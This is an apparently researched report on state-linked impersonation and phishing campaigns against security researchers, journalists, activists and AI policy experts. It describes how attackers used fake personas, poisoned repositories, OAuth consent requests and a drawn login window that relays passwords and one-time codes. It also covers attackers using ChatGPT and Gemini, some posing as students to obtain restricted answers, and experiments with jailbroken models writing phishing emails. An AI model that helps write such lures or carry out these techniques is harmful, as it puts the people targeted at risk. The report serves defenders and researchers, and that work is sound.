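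Google exposed the campaign on 25 January 2021, and Twitter and the code-sharing site GitHub suspended the accounts. The group returned within two months. On 17 March it set up a website for an invented company, supposedly in Turkey, that offered security testing. According to Google's *Update on campaign targeting security researchers*, two of the group's new LinkedIn profiles posed as recruiters for antivirus and security companies. The listed profiles include a human resources director at "Trend Macro", apparently a slip for the real company Trend Micro. When Google reported the new website, it had not seen the site infect anyone.

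Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes another campaign, which the company thought was likely the work of the same people. One persona spent months discussing shared interests with a researcher and trying to collaborate. The attackers made contact on X (formerly Twitter) and moved to an encrypted messaging app such as Signal or WhatsApp. They sent a file only after winning a researcher's trust, and the file exploited a zero-day in popular software. The maker issued a fix on 12 September 2023.

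The malicious code checked whether it was running in a virtual machine before it reported back to the attackers. Malware often does this to hide from investigators. A virtual machine would still protect the researcher's real files, but a file that seems harmless inside one could be dangerous elsewhere.

The group had also published a program on GitHub in September 2022 and updated it several times. It downloaded debugging symbols, extra information that helps a researcher understand how a finished program works. Google called it useful on the surface, but it could fetch and run any code the attackers chose. It had been available for about a year when Google issued its warning. Google did not say how many people had used it, but advised anyone who had used it to make sure their computer was clean, which would probably mean reinstalling the operating system.

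### The same trick for cryptocurrency

Later North Korean campaigns that used shared code have mostly pursued money. In July 2023 GitHub warned of invitations to collaborate on repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code. The code in these repositories fetched malicious packages, which are ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. SecurityWeek reports that many of the targets worked in cryptocurrency, blockchain or online gambling, and a few in cybersecurity. GitHub attributed the campaign to a North Korean group and said the attackers had not broken into its own systems.

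*North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes a likely North Korean group that sent developers programming exercises as bait. Developers applying for a job have a strong reason to run the code because they cannot complete the exercise without it.

A larger campaign did not depend on approaching each victim personally. According to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (November 2026), hackers linked to North Korea had planted malicious code in thousands of repositories. The security company SafeDep found one of their programs, written in Python, in 375 of them. The program looked up transactions on the Ethereum blockchain to find more code to run.

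These cases are good evidence that North Korean groups still use shared code to break into computers, but weak evidence that they still seek unpublished research. A researcher who downloads an infected repository is at risk whatever the group's aim, because malware meant for a cryptocurrency wallet can also copy passwords and files.

### Sending a file and running one

Song's alleged victims and the security researchers both did something they often do for colleagues. A victim who emailed a program to the false professor lost that program and anything else she attached, while the researchers who built the North Korean project potentially lost everything on the computer, including work they had never discussed with the persona.

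The cases also left different evidence. The North Korean malware connected to servers that investigators could trace, and Microsoft's software detected it as it ran. An email with source code attached looks like normal work, and the only record may be in the sender's mailbox. This may partly explain why Song allegedly continued for five years, whereas Google and Microsoft exposed the North Korean accounts within about seven months of their first activity. Prosecutors also need more time than security companies because they have to prepare a case for court.

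Google and Microsoft both recommended opening unfamiliar projects on a separate or virtual machine. That limits the damage from infected code but would not have protected anyone who sent software to Song. Checking with the real professor would have protected them, but it would not have worked against many of the North Korean personas, which were invented.

### What an AI researcher could give away

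Neither case concerned AI, but AI researchers share their work in much the same way, and several of their most valuable materials are small.

| Material | Typical size | How an impersonator could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, experiment notes, test questions | Usually a few megabytes or less | An email attachment, or an invitation to a private repository |
| Datasets | From a small spreadsheet to many terabytes | An attachment if small, otherwise a download link |
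| Weights of a small model | Several gigabytes or more | A download link |
| Weights of the largest models | Hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes | Access to the servers that store them |
| Access tokens | One line of text | An email or a chat message |

Requests for source code are the closest parallel to the Song case. A request for the training script behind a paper, or for the unpublished questions a lab uses to test a model for dangerous abilities, could read almost exactly like the email about NASCART-GT. The recipient might have even less reason to hesitate, because research code often has no export label or other marking that shows it is sensitive.

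Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are harder to send than code. Developers commonly store each one in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up about 2 terabytes. Gmail limits attachments to 25 megabytes, but a researcher could share the smaller model through a link. Copying the larger one over a 100-megabit connection would take almost two days, so a lab that monitors large transfers would have time to notice. A lab can also set up its servers so that no single employee can copy the weights out. Many developers publish their models' weights, and an attacker doesn't need to trick anyone into sending those.

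An access token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. It is especially dangerous because it is short enough to send in a message, yet an attacker who obtains it can download whatever it unlocks, including datasets and model weights too large to email. Sharing a token is similar to the mistake Giles made when he sent his 16-character passwords to the supposed State Department official. A token that expires quickly or opens only one folder would give an attacker much less.

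The North Korean method would also suit attacks on AI researchers, who routinely download one another's repositories and run the code to reproduce results. Model files in some older formats can also run commands when a program loads them, while newer formats such as safetensors are designed to hold only data. Researchers often keep access tokens in files on the same computer. Malware in a shared project could collect these tokens without anyone asking for them, unless the researcher runs the project on a machine that holds none.

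## Fake investigative journalists and the use of language models

In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a Washington-based news organisation, published *China Targets*, an investigation into how the Chinese government harasses its critics abroad. More than 100 journalists from over 30 countries worked on it. Hackers soon began posing as ICIJ journalists in messages to activists, and as whistleblowers in messages to ICIJ's staff.

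In *Tall Tales*, a Citizen Lab report produced with ICIJ, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026) traced these messages to two campaigns and linked both to the Chinese government with high confidence. One impersonator also sent a link that came from ChatGPT, which is rare direct evidence of how such operators use language models.

### Passwords in one campaign, permissions in the other

Brown and colleagues call the larger campaign GLITTER CARP. It sought the email passwords of Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and of journalists who write about them. Some of its fake Google login pages could also relay one-time codes. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist in exile in Britain, received at least 13 of its emails in a month. Like Kimsuky, the group used web beacons to learn when a target opened a message, and loaded them from websites that displayed a cocktail recipe copied from a food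 blog.

Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a well-known Uyghur film director, followed by an emailed link to preview a documentary. He confirmed that the film company named in the link existed, but the web address was not the company's. He closed the page when it asked for his Google login. Later he received a fake Google security alert in Traditional Chinese, which he does not read. He opened it because he was still thinking about the earlier link.

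When a supposed ICIJ journalist contacted an employee of the Uyghur Human Rights Project on Signal, the employee asked the sender to email as well, as a precaution. The attackers sent an email too, so the second channel did not verify the sender's identity.

The attackers in the smaller campaign, SEQUIN CARP, mainly emailed journalists and sought access to their mail through OAuth, a system that lets people connect an outside app to their account without giving the app their password. The emails linked to Google's real login page, which displayed a request for an app to read, write, send and delete the journalist's mail. If she agreed, the attackers would receive a token that gave them access to her mailbox. A security key would not have stopped this, because she would have been logging in to the genuine site.

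Brown and colleagues warn that such a token can keep working after a password change, though according to Google documentation they cite, a change may cancel tokens for Gmail. A victim should therefore remove the app in the account's settings and not rely on a new password.

### A whistleblower with a borrowed story

SEQUIN CARP put more effort into its personas than into its technology. On 4 June 2025, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that a Beijing court assistant named Bin Bai had fled to Japan after allegedly stealing public money. On 17 June, an X account in his name protested his innocence at length. Three days later, Scilla Alecci, who had coordinated *China Targets*, received an email from "Bin Bai" with the same story and a link to documents that supposedly cleared him.

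The court assistant was probably real, but Brown and colleagues think the attackers probably created the X account. A journalist who looked him up would have found a news report by a respected outlet and what appeared to be his own description of events. The attackers then made the story less convincing by sending the email under the name Hans Witting. Their next message used the name of a real China researcher in the United States.

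Alecci suspected a trap but kept corresponding, and repeatedly asked for another way to see the documents. Three weeks after her last request, the attackers sent another link that used the same trick. The supposed whistleblower eventually complained of having spent "a lot of time and energy" on her, according to ICIJ. In September, a second supposed whistleblower sent her the same kind of link, which she ignored.

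The group probably also emailed a reporter who covers the Pentagon, offering information about protests at a US Army parade. The link in the email no longer worked when investigators received it, so they inferred the group's involvement from the link's format and the email's style.

Brown and colleagues report that dozens of members of civil society were targeted, while ICIJ gives a count of at least a dozen. Neither identifies anyone who lost an account, but the investigators learned of most of these cases from people who had noticed something wrong. Even failed attempts did some damage. Tohti said that other activists had pulled back from working with his organisation because they feared becoming targets, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers led phishing campaigns targeting journalists and activists, researchers say*.

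### The evidence for hired hackers

The link to China is based on the choice of targets, earlier findings by security firms, and traces of simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. GLITTER CARP registered a domain with ICIJ's initials scrambled, and the site's unfinished home page was in simplified Chinese. SEQUIN CARP used a Chinese notification service to learn when somebody clicked.

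Brown and colleagues have only medium confidence that commercial contractors did the work. GLITTER CARP's servers also appeared in attacks on Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Brown and colleagues argue that a government unit would normally have a narrower range of targets, whereas a company might be working on several contracts. SEQUIN CARP kept using one technique after it had failed, which they take as a sign of a small budget.

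Both arguments are indirect. A poorly trained government team might also know only one technique, and a large agency might pursue activists and chip companies at once. Evidence from outside the case offers stronger support. Documents leaked from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, list a price of about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry, and in March 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals over an alleged hackers-for-hire system. This shows that the Chinese state buys such services, but not that it did so in this case. The Record went further than the evidence when it called the operators "freelance hackers".

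Nobody has identified the agency that gave the orders. The Chinese embassy in Washington told ICIJ that China opposes all cyberattacks and called transnational repression "a completely fabricated narrative".

### Seven months with a false reporter

In May 2025, Kuochun Hung, the chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media organisation Watchout, received an email from someone posing as Yi-Shan Chen. The real Chen edits the Taiwanese magazine *CommonWealth* and belongs to ICIJ's network but is not an ICIJ employee. The impersonator claimed to work for ICIJ and asked for an interview about Taiwanese politics and Watchout's planned events.

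Hung had doubts from the start. He told ICIJ that the questions were "too entry-level for a senior journalist". Chen's name was in English letters instead of Chinese characters, and the email had not come from ICIJ's domain. Hung decided to reply to find out more.

The conversation moved to Line, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, where the impersonator used Chen's name and photograph. The false Chen said an American ICIJ journalist would meet Hung in Taipei, then sent a link to the interview questions and remarked on how important information security was for journalists.

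The link opened a page on Google Drawings, where the attackers had drawn an error message with a "Verify Now" button that led to a fake login page. As with the Google Sites page sent to Israeli professors, the first page's address belonged to Google.

When Hung did not use the button, the impersonator posing as Chen sent links to copies of two ICIJ pages, one about *China Targets* and one about a reporter. The *China Targets* copy changed only the contact address, so anyone who used it to check with ICIJ would have reached the attackers. Hung pretended not to understand, and the impersonator gave up.

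A few weeks later the impersonator returned with questions about religious organisations in Taiwan and the White House's latest national security strategy. As with Kimsuky's questions to policy experts, the answers might have been useful to the impersonator even if Hung never opened a link. Hung noticed that most messages arrived during office hours. One linked to the biography of an American newspaper's correspondent in China, and the address ended in "source=chatgpt.com".

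In December, Hung complained that his phone was working badly, and the false Chen offered him a new Samsung. Hung suggested sending it to a convenience store in central Taipei, a common way to receive parcels there. The impersonator replied that somebody would bring it to the store in person. The store did not accept private packages. Hung gave a second address, but no phone arrived there.

The false Chen approached at least five people in Taiwan and offered phones to two of them, but neither received one. The phones' purpose is therefore unknown, but a phone prepared by an attacker could expose everything its owner does on it. If the offer was serious, the group had someone in Taipei who could deliver the phones.

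### What the ChatGPT link proves

ChatGPT adds a source tag to links in its answers so that websites can see where their visitors come from. The impersonator evidently copied the link without removing the tag. The link shows that someone used ChatGPT to find a page about an American correspondent, perhaps to make the story of the visiting journalist more convincing. Hung concluded that the supposed spy was using ChatGPT to research targets, but the link does not prove this, nor does it show whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

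Other signs of AI in the two campaigns are weaker. An email to a Tibetan activist gave its sender three different names, which Brown and colleagues suggest a language model may have made up. They add that the security firm Volexity saw similar mistakes as a sign of automation with little human oversight. A badly filled-in template could also explain the different names. ICIJ thought the "Bin Bai" email sounded AI-generated because of its formal phrases and dashes, but people write like that too.

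### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could see

Better evidence comes from companies that run the models, because they can read what an operator typed. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts the company banned. Their users wrote in Chinese and targeted American universities and think tanks, Taiwan's chip industry and critics of the Chinese Communist Party, among others. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

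These users typically asked ChatGPT for a short, polite email from an academic, a company or a conference organiser, then asked it to adjust the tone, use regional terms or mention particular institutions. They produced messages in Chinese, English and Japanese, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI concluded that they mainly gained "incremental efficiency" in work they were already doing.

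The accounts overlapped with a group that Volexity calls UTA0388. Volexity had its own strong evidence that this group used language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. UTA0388 sent malware to some of the same Uyghur and Tibetan organisations as GLITTER CARP, but Brown and colleagues treat the two groups as separate in one passage and as the same in another. OpenAI may therefore not have been watching the person who wrote to Hung.

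OpenAI could see the drafts but not what happened to them outside its service. The same users had looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to collect targets from web pages and generate suitable content for each, but OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead.

Google runs Gemini and also investigates attacks, so it can sometimes see both how attackers use the model and the attacks themselves. In 2025 it reported that North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups were trying to use AI to research targets and create lures. It also said that some users posed as students or researchers to get restricted answers from the model.

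By February 2026 Google could connect some prompts to real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for particular email accounts and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. Charming Kitten gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply. A North Korean group that poses as recruiters researched job roles and salaries at defence and security companies.

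A case in the May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* shows how detailed research on targets has become. Someone asked a model to identify the exact computer a prominent target used and to find photographs of the person using it. The same edition covers a pro-Russian influence campaign that apparently cloned the voices of real journalists for false videos. The videos were public propaganda, but a cloned voice could also make a phone call a less reliable way to check someone's identity. In September, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is a sensible assumption for defenders rather than a measurement of how many threat actors use AI.

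Microsoft sees more of what reaches its customers' mailboxes and computers than of what attackers type into other companies' models. In March 2026 it reported that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code or media, while people still chose the targets and decided when to act. It had not yet seen large-scale use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Microsoft also said that removing grammatical errors increases click rates, but gave no figures.

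Its best example of a long deception is North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. A person still does the job, but uses AI to answer colleagues' messages, keep a consistent tone and respond to technical questions, sometimes for several identities. These workers have also used voice-changing software in job interviews.

Automation has advanced since then. In November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). The tools were fast but left obvious traces. The November edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a wider shift from simple prompts to systems of several cooperating agents. Microsoft's remark about agents is therefore out of date for hacking in general. But the attack Otto describes was a break-in, which does not necessarily show that an agent can win a scholar's trust.

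### How often people click

Field reports rarely show whether AI-written messages work better than human ones, because nobody knows how many people received each kind, but experiments can compare the two.

Heiding and colleagues tested fully automated spear-phishing in 2024. Their system, built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for information about each volunteer and wrote a personalised email. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a larger experiment at a university, with emails that appeared to be internal. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), older Californians who had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour received AI-written emails. In the newest of these studies, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), American workers rated AI-written messages and chose what they would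 do with them.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | Generic phishing, human experts, AI alone, AI with human help | 12, 54, 54 and 56 per cent clicked |
| University experiment summarised in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* | 9,000 | AI and communications professionals | Equally effective |
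| *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* | 108 | No human-written emails | About 11 per cent clicked |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | 180, giving 1,436 ratings | Four levels of personalization | They chose to open the link in 36.9 per cent of responses |

The 2024 result matters mainly for cost, because the model matched the experts without needing their time. Both did far better than generic phishing. But each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 54 and 56 per cent amounts to less than one person. Both models are now obsolete, and the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

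The 11 per cent among older people is not evidence that AI has become less persuasive since 2024, because the emails, the participants and the degree of tailoring all differed, and there was no human-written email for comparison.

*Engineered Persuasion* better isolates the effect of tailoring. Each additional level of personalization raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 13 to 46 per cent). If 37 per cent of people would open the link in a message, one more level would raise that to about 43 per cent. The most personalized messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalized on a 100-point scale of how convincing they were. But the participants knew they were judging messages in a study, and they only said whether they would open the link.

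Researchers rely on surveys partly for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social media posts to generate tailored emails, but did not test them on the people they were written for. One group of volunteers rated the AI-written emails and another rated real phishing emails from an industry database, with the same two harmless emails added to each set. The database emails may be an easy standard to beat, because somebody had already recognised them as phishing.

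None of these experiments reproduced the harmless first message and weeks of friendly correspondence that Kimsuky and Charming Kitten use before sending a link. They also did not measure how many experts would answer a policy question from someone posing as a colleague.

### Cheaper messages or longer conversations

The field evidence gives good support to the view that models mainly remove language errors and save time. OpenAI saw users polishing and translating emails, Google saw users researching targets, and Check Point suspected that AI was behind the polished emails to Israeli professors. The groups had used the same personas and lures before these tools existed.

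Language models can still change who gets approached by reducing the work each target takes. Google thought the time needed for each target had limited the 2025 attacks on Russia specialists. If a model does the reading and drafting, the same staff can write to more people, including junior researchers who would not previously have been worth weeks of work. GLITTER CARP already approached some people with only slight ties to the groups it was targeting, though cheap contractors could explain that just as well as AI could.

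The greater worry is that models let a small team hold many tailored conversations at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this "rapport-building phishing" and describes models keeping up believable exchanges over several messages, but it does not identify a particular conversation that a model conducted. The closest example is Microsoft's account of North Korean IT workers, who are people using AI to help them write. No published case yet shows a state group using a model to win a researcher's trust without a person directing it.

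That gap in the evidence is only slightly reassuring, because current models can easily write a consistent correspondence over several weeks, and a target would have little way of knowing that a model had written it. OpenAI and Google cannot read prompts sent to a model on an attacker's own servers, and Kimsuky already runs models that way. The field evidence suggests that attackers widely use models to help with research and writing, and sometimes use them under human direction in long deceptions. How often models carry on these conversations automatically is unknown.

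Better writing would not have removed most of the clues that exposed the false ICIJ journalists. Hung noticed the basic questions, the wrong address and the office hours. Another impersonator told a Taiwanese foreign ministry official that "headquarters" had supplied the official's contact details, though journalists seldom use that word for their newsroom. A language model could correct some of these mistakes if its operator knew to ask, but it could not give the sender a genuine ICIJ address or make the real Yi-Shan Chen confirm the interview.

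## Campaigns against people who work on AI, 2024 to 2026

A year before the fake ICIJ journalists appeared, Chinese-speaking hackers wrote to people in the American AI industry and tried to infect the computers of a few people connected with one AI organisation. Iranian hackers later approached Israeli computer scientists, though mainly under the pretext of cybersecurity. By 2026, TA419, which Proofpoint describes as China-aligned, was sending fake invitations to AI policy experts.

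### A complaint about an AI tool

In May 2024 several people received an email from a stranger who claimed to use an AI tool at work and to have had problems with it. The stranger said the details were in an attached zip file, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). Anyone who opened the shortcut inside the file saw a document while SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan, installed itself in the background. This type of malware lets someone else operate the computer, and SugarGh0st could record keystrokes and send data to the attackers.

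Software developers expect complaints from strangers, often with a file attached, so the sender did not need a well-known name or weeks of friendly correspondence. The sender also wanted to be connected with "technical personnel". A recipient who could not help might have forwarded the email to an engineer, who would then have received the malware from a colleague.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports fewer than ten targets. Public sources suggested that all of them were directly connected to one leading AI organisation in the United States, which Proofpoint did not name. The firm had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns since November 2023, when Cisco's security research team, Talos, first described the malware. Targets in the other campaigns included an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a government body in South Asia. Almost all the recipients'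 addresses appeared to be public.

In other cases, Cisco Talos found the same malware with academic decoy documents, including a registration form for a research conference, the abstract of a paper from another conference, and details of a conference on political science and international relations.

The evidence about who sent the 2024 emails is thin. SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and both Talos and Proofpoint found traces of the Chinese language in earlier campaigns. Proofpoint said it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution. Even if the senders spoke Chinese, they may not have worked for the Chinese government, and criminals also use the older program.

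Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, because they chose AI experts and showed interest in a specific piece of software. It also noted that the emails coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American efforts to limit China's access to generative AI. That report is unlikely to have prompted the emails, because Proofpoint lists the malicious files as first appearing the same day, but the dispute over access was already well under way.

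### The attempt on OpenAI's staff

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had tried to infect its employees' computers earlier that year. Fiegerman (2024) reports in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* that the attackers posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer support emails to staff. The attachments contained malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said the attempt had failed and that its existing security controls had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes.

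Proofpoint also calls the group behind the May emails SweetSpecter. The pretext and the year match too, so OpenAI was probably the organisation that Proofpoint did not name.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) credits "a credible source" with linking certain ChatGPT accounts to the group. According to The Washington Times (2024), that source's security team had seen the group sending emails to OpenAI employees. OpenAI then contacted the people it believed to be targets. A filter can stop an email without anyone realising that it belongs to an espionage campaign, so a warning from another organisation is useful even when the attack has failed.

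The Washington Times also reports that the attackers wrote to both personal and corporate addresses. OpenAI's statement about its security controls covered only the corporate addresses.

While SweetSpecter was attacking OpenAI, it was also using the company's models to research software vulnerabilities, write code and look for ways to avoid detection. OpenAI, unlike most targets, could see its attackers at work, and it banned their accounts.

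Employees can also steal from an AI company by using access they already have, without needing to deceive a colleague. In March 2024, two months before the SugarGh0st emails, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm.

### A congressman's draft bill

In July and August 2025, a group that Proofpoint calls TA415 posed as John Moolenaar, the Republican congressman who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It wrote to specialists in trade and US-China relations in the US government, think tanks and universities. The campaign did not target AI experts, but its pretext was similar to one that TA419 later used.

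The emails asked for comments on a draft law that would create a broad system of sanctions against China. They told recipients that their "insights are essential", according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese Group Accused of Using Fake U.S. Rep. Email to Spy* (2025). The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) also lists business groups, Washington law firms and at least one foreign government as recipients.

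In July the group had also posed as the US-China Business Council and invited people to a closed-door briefing on American relations with China and Taiwan.

The attackers posing as Moolenaar wrote from public webmail accounts. They put the House of Representatives' domain name before the @ sign, where users can choose almost any text, and in one address they also replaced the "l" in "mail" with an "i". Only the part after the @ sign shows which service an address belongs to.

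Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes what happened to people who accepted the invitation to comment. A link led to a password-protected archive on an ordinary cloud storage service. A shortcut in the archive opened a damaged PDF and ran a hidden script, which downloaded part of Visual Studio Code, a genuine Microsoft program for writing software. The script then set up a remote tunnel, a feature of the program that lets programmers use their own computer from somewhere else. It sent the attackers the code needed to connect, along with details of the computer and the contents of several of the user's folders. The attackers could then browse the other files and run commands. The script ran again every two hours.

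The remote access came from Microsoft's own software, so an antivirus program had less to detect. A code editor would be much harder to spot at an AI lab, where many people use one every day, than on a trade lawyer's computer, where it might look out of place.

Moolenaar's staff became suspicious when they began receiving emailed inquiries. A recipient who contacts the supposed sender's office can therefore expose a whole campaign, even if she only wants to ask about the draft. When news of the campaign came out in September, it was unclear whether any of the emails had succeeded.

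The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, describes a January 2025 attack on four of the committee's own staff, who were working on a confidential investigation into ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. The attackers posed as a representative of ZPMC's North American business and tried to steal the employees' Microsoft 365 logins through a fake file-sharing page, without using malware.

The committee concluded that both campaigns belonged to a wider espionage effort backed by the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called the impersonation "a profound escalation". He also cited reports that somebody had used AI that summer to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in calls to senior officials. An impersonator could now fake a congressman's voice as well as write in his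 name, so a phone call is a good check only if the recipient makes it, using a number she found herself.

The committee is both a victim and a fierce critic of Beijing, but Proofpoint independently reached a similar view, attributing the 2025 emails to TA415 with high confidence based on servers, methods and choice of targets. American indictments from 2020 describe the group as a private contractor in Chengdu that traded as Chengdu 404 Network Technology. The company had done business with I-Soon, the contractor whose price list later leaked, and some of the indicted members reportedly claimed links to China's Ministry of State Security.

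This is much stronger evidence than a few traces of Chinese in SugarGh0st, because it identifies a company and specific people. It does not show who ordered the emails. In September 2024, TA415 had used the same kind of remote tunnel against aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing organisations. Its move to trade experts during trade talks suggests that a client wanted different information, though Proofpoint cautions that the reasons for such changes are often hard to determine.

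### A question about Claude and the military

Since at least April 2025, TA419 had been trying to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. Proofpoint gave the first public account of the group on 1 October 2026, according to Mascellino (2026) in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*.

In February 2026 the group began targeting people who work on AI. It posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank with the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude".

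The subject was in the news that month because Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly disputing how the military could use Claude. Military officials had threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could give them more control over its products. The Pentagon then gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to decide, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*.

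An analyst who worked on military AI would have had opinions on all this and good reason to share them with Anthropic. A company under such pressure might well ask outsiders for advice, and might prefer to do so quietly. A recipient who thought Anthropic wanted to keep the request quiet would have been less likely to mention the email to colleagues or to others at Anthropic, who could have exposed it.

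The analyst's feedback could have been useful even without a password, as Kimsuky's policy questions show. But all the later steps Proofpoint documented in TA419's campaigns led towards stealing a login.

### Invitations from Parker and Crebo-Rediker

On 8 July 2026 TA419 began sending emails in the name of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science office. It later switched to impersonating Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) describes two lures. One offered a seat on an "AI Policy Advisory Committee". The other asked recipients to help write a report about supply chains and export controls for AI, supposedly for the Senate's foreign relations committee. The attackers had invented both the advisory committee and the report.

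Parker was a convincing person to impersonate because people who work on AI policy would know her name, and a former official no longer has a government address, so an unfamiliar private one is not suspicious in itself. The lures were also well chosen, since experts often sit on advisory committees and contribute to official reports, and accepting an invitation requires little at first. The name "AI Policy Advisory Committee" is so ordinary that a recipient who found nothing about it online might have assumed it was new. The supposed Senate report was easier to check, because the committee's staff could have said at once whether they were writing one.

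The first emails were harmless openers, and TA419 sent a link only to people who replied.

TA419 approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). One of them, the AI policy expert Alex Engler, recognised the impostor. In a field this small, a recipient who spots the deception probably knows several of the other targets and can warn them. Such a warning is more useful if it also describes the invitation, because people who had heard only that someone was impersonating Lynne Parker would have had no reason to distrust an email in Heidi Crebo-Rediker's name.

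### From the reply to the open account

A target who answered received a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. The link led to a relay phishing page, which worked as follows:

1. The first site displayed a false loading screen for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, and checked whether the visitor was human. Such a check can keep out the automated scanners that security companies use to inspect links.
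2. A second site showed what looked like a shared OneDrive folder containing documents.
3. When the target clicked on a document or on the prompt to sign in, a Chrome window with a Microsoft login seemed to open.
4. The attackers' server relayed the login to Microsoft, which let them copy the session cookies.

The Chrome window was a fake that the attackers had drawn inside the web page. The address bar in a drawn window can show Microsoft's real address, which defeats the common advice to check the address before typing a password. The true address is in the bar at the top of the browser itself. The target can also try to drag the login window past the edge of the browser, which works only if the window is real.

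The attackers had built the page from a publicly available tool and added their own script, which let them watch the victim's progress live and entered each one-time code as soon as it was valid. The script also accepted Microsoft's offer to keep the user signed in, so the stolen session would last longer. In 2021 the people behind the false SOAS conference had probably planned to enter each password by hand.

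Markovic writes that the login would also pass conditional access checks, the extra rules an employer can set about who may sign in and under what circumstances.

Otto notes that Proofpoint did not identify any victims or say whether TA419 had got into any accounts. Similar emails have worked elsewhere. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes a separate operation that Cisco Talos discovered in March 2026, when hackers were writing to academics, think tanks and civil society groups in Taiwan, using lures that included legislative documents and invitations that imitated real events. Talos eventually found about 350 compromised computers and other devices in eight Asian countries. The lack of reported results for TA419 is therefore weak evidence that its emails failed.

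### How strong the link to China is

TA419's choice of targets fits Chinese interests well. Besides the lookalike domains for American and international organisations, it registered one imitating the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association, which handles Japan's unofficial relations with Taiwan, and another imitating the office of Japan's defence minister. China is the most obvious of the few governments that would want to read the mail of American experts on chip exports as well as that of Japanese defence specialists and people who deal with Taiwan.

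TA419 usually registers domains through the same company, gives them names that suggest file sharing or cloud services, and hides its servers behind a large commercial network that many ordinary websites also use. These habits help analysts connect its campaigns to one another, but they do not show where the operators work or who pays them.

Proofpoint's wording reflects this by calling TA419 "China-aligned" but TA415, whose members American prosecutors have named, "Chinese state-sponsored". Some of the press coverage was less careful. The opening of Greig's article describes the hacking groups as backed by the Chinese government, and both the opening and the headline say that they targeted AI companies. The targets the article then describes worked for universities, think tanks and law firms. TA419's emails did mention an AI company, but only as the sender's supposed employer.

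China has repeatedly denied conducting cyber espionage and accuses the United States of hacking Chinese targets. In 2024, it dismissed American allegations of cyberattacks as smear campaigns. These general denials do not address the domains, the false committee or the login page.

### Policy as well as technology

Proofpoint believes TA419's campaigns probably help Chinese intelligence follow how American AI policy and regulation are developing. In its view, the group was interested in policymaking as well as technology theft. Proofpoint regards the emails about AI as an extension of the group's earlier work on defence, energy and foreign policy, and expects the impersonation of real experts to continue.

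The targets support this reading. Think tanks and law firms seldom hold a developer's training code or model weights. Their email is more likely to contain unpublished drafts, comments on proposed rules, and correspondence with officials and companies. American export controls help determine which chips Chinese developers can buy, so early news of a change would be valuable to the Chinese government and Chinese companies that need to order chips before it takes effect.

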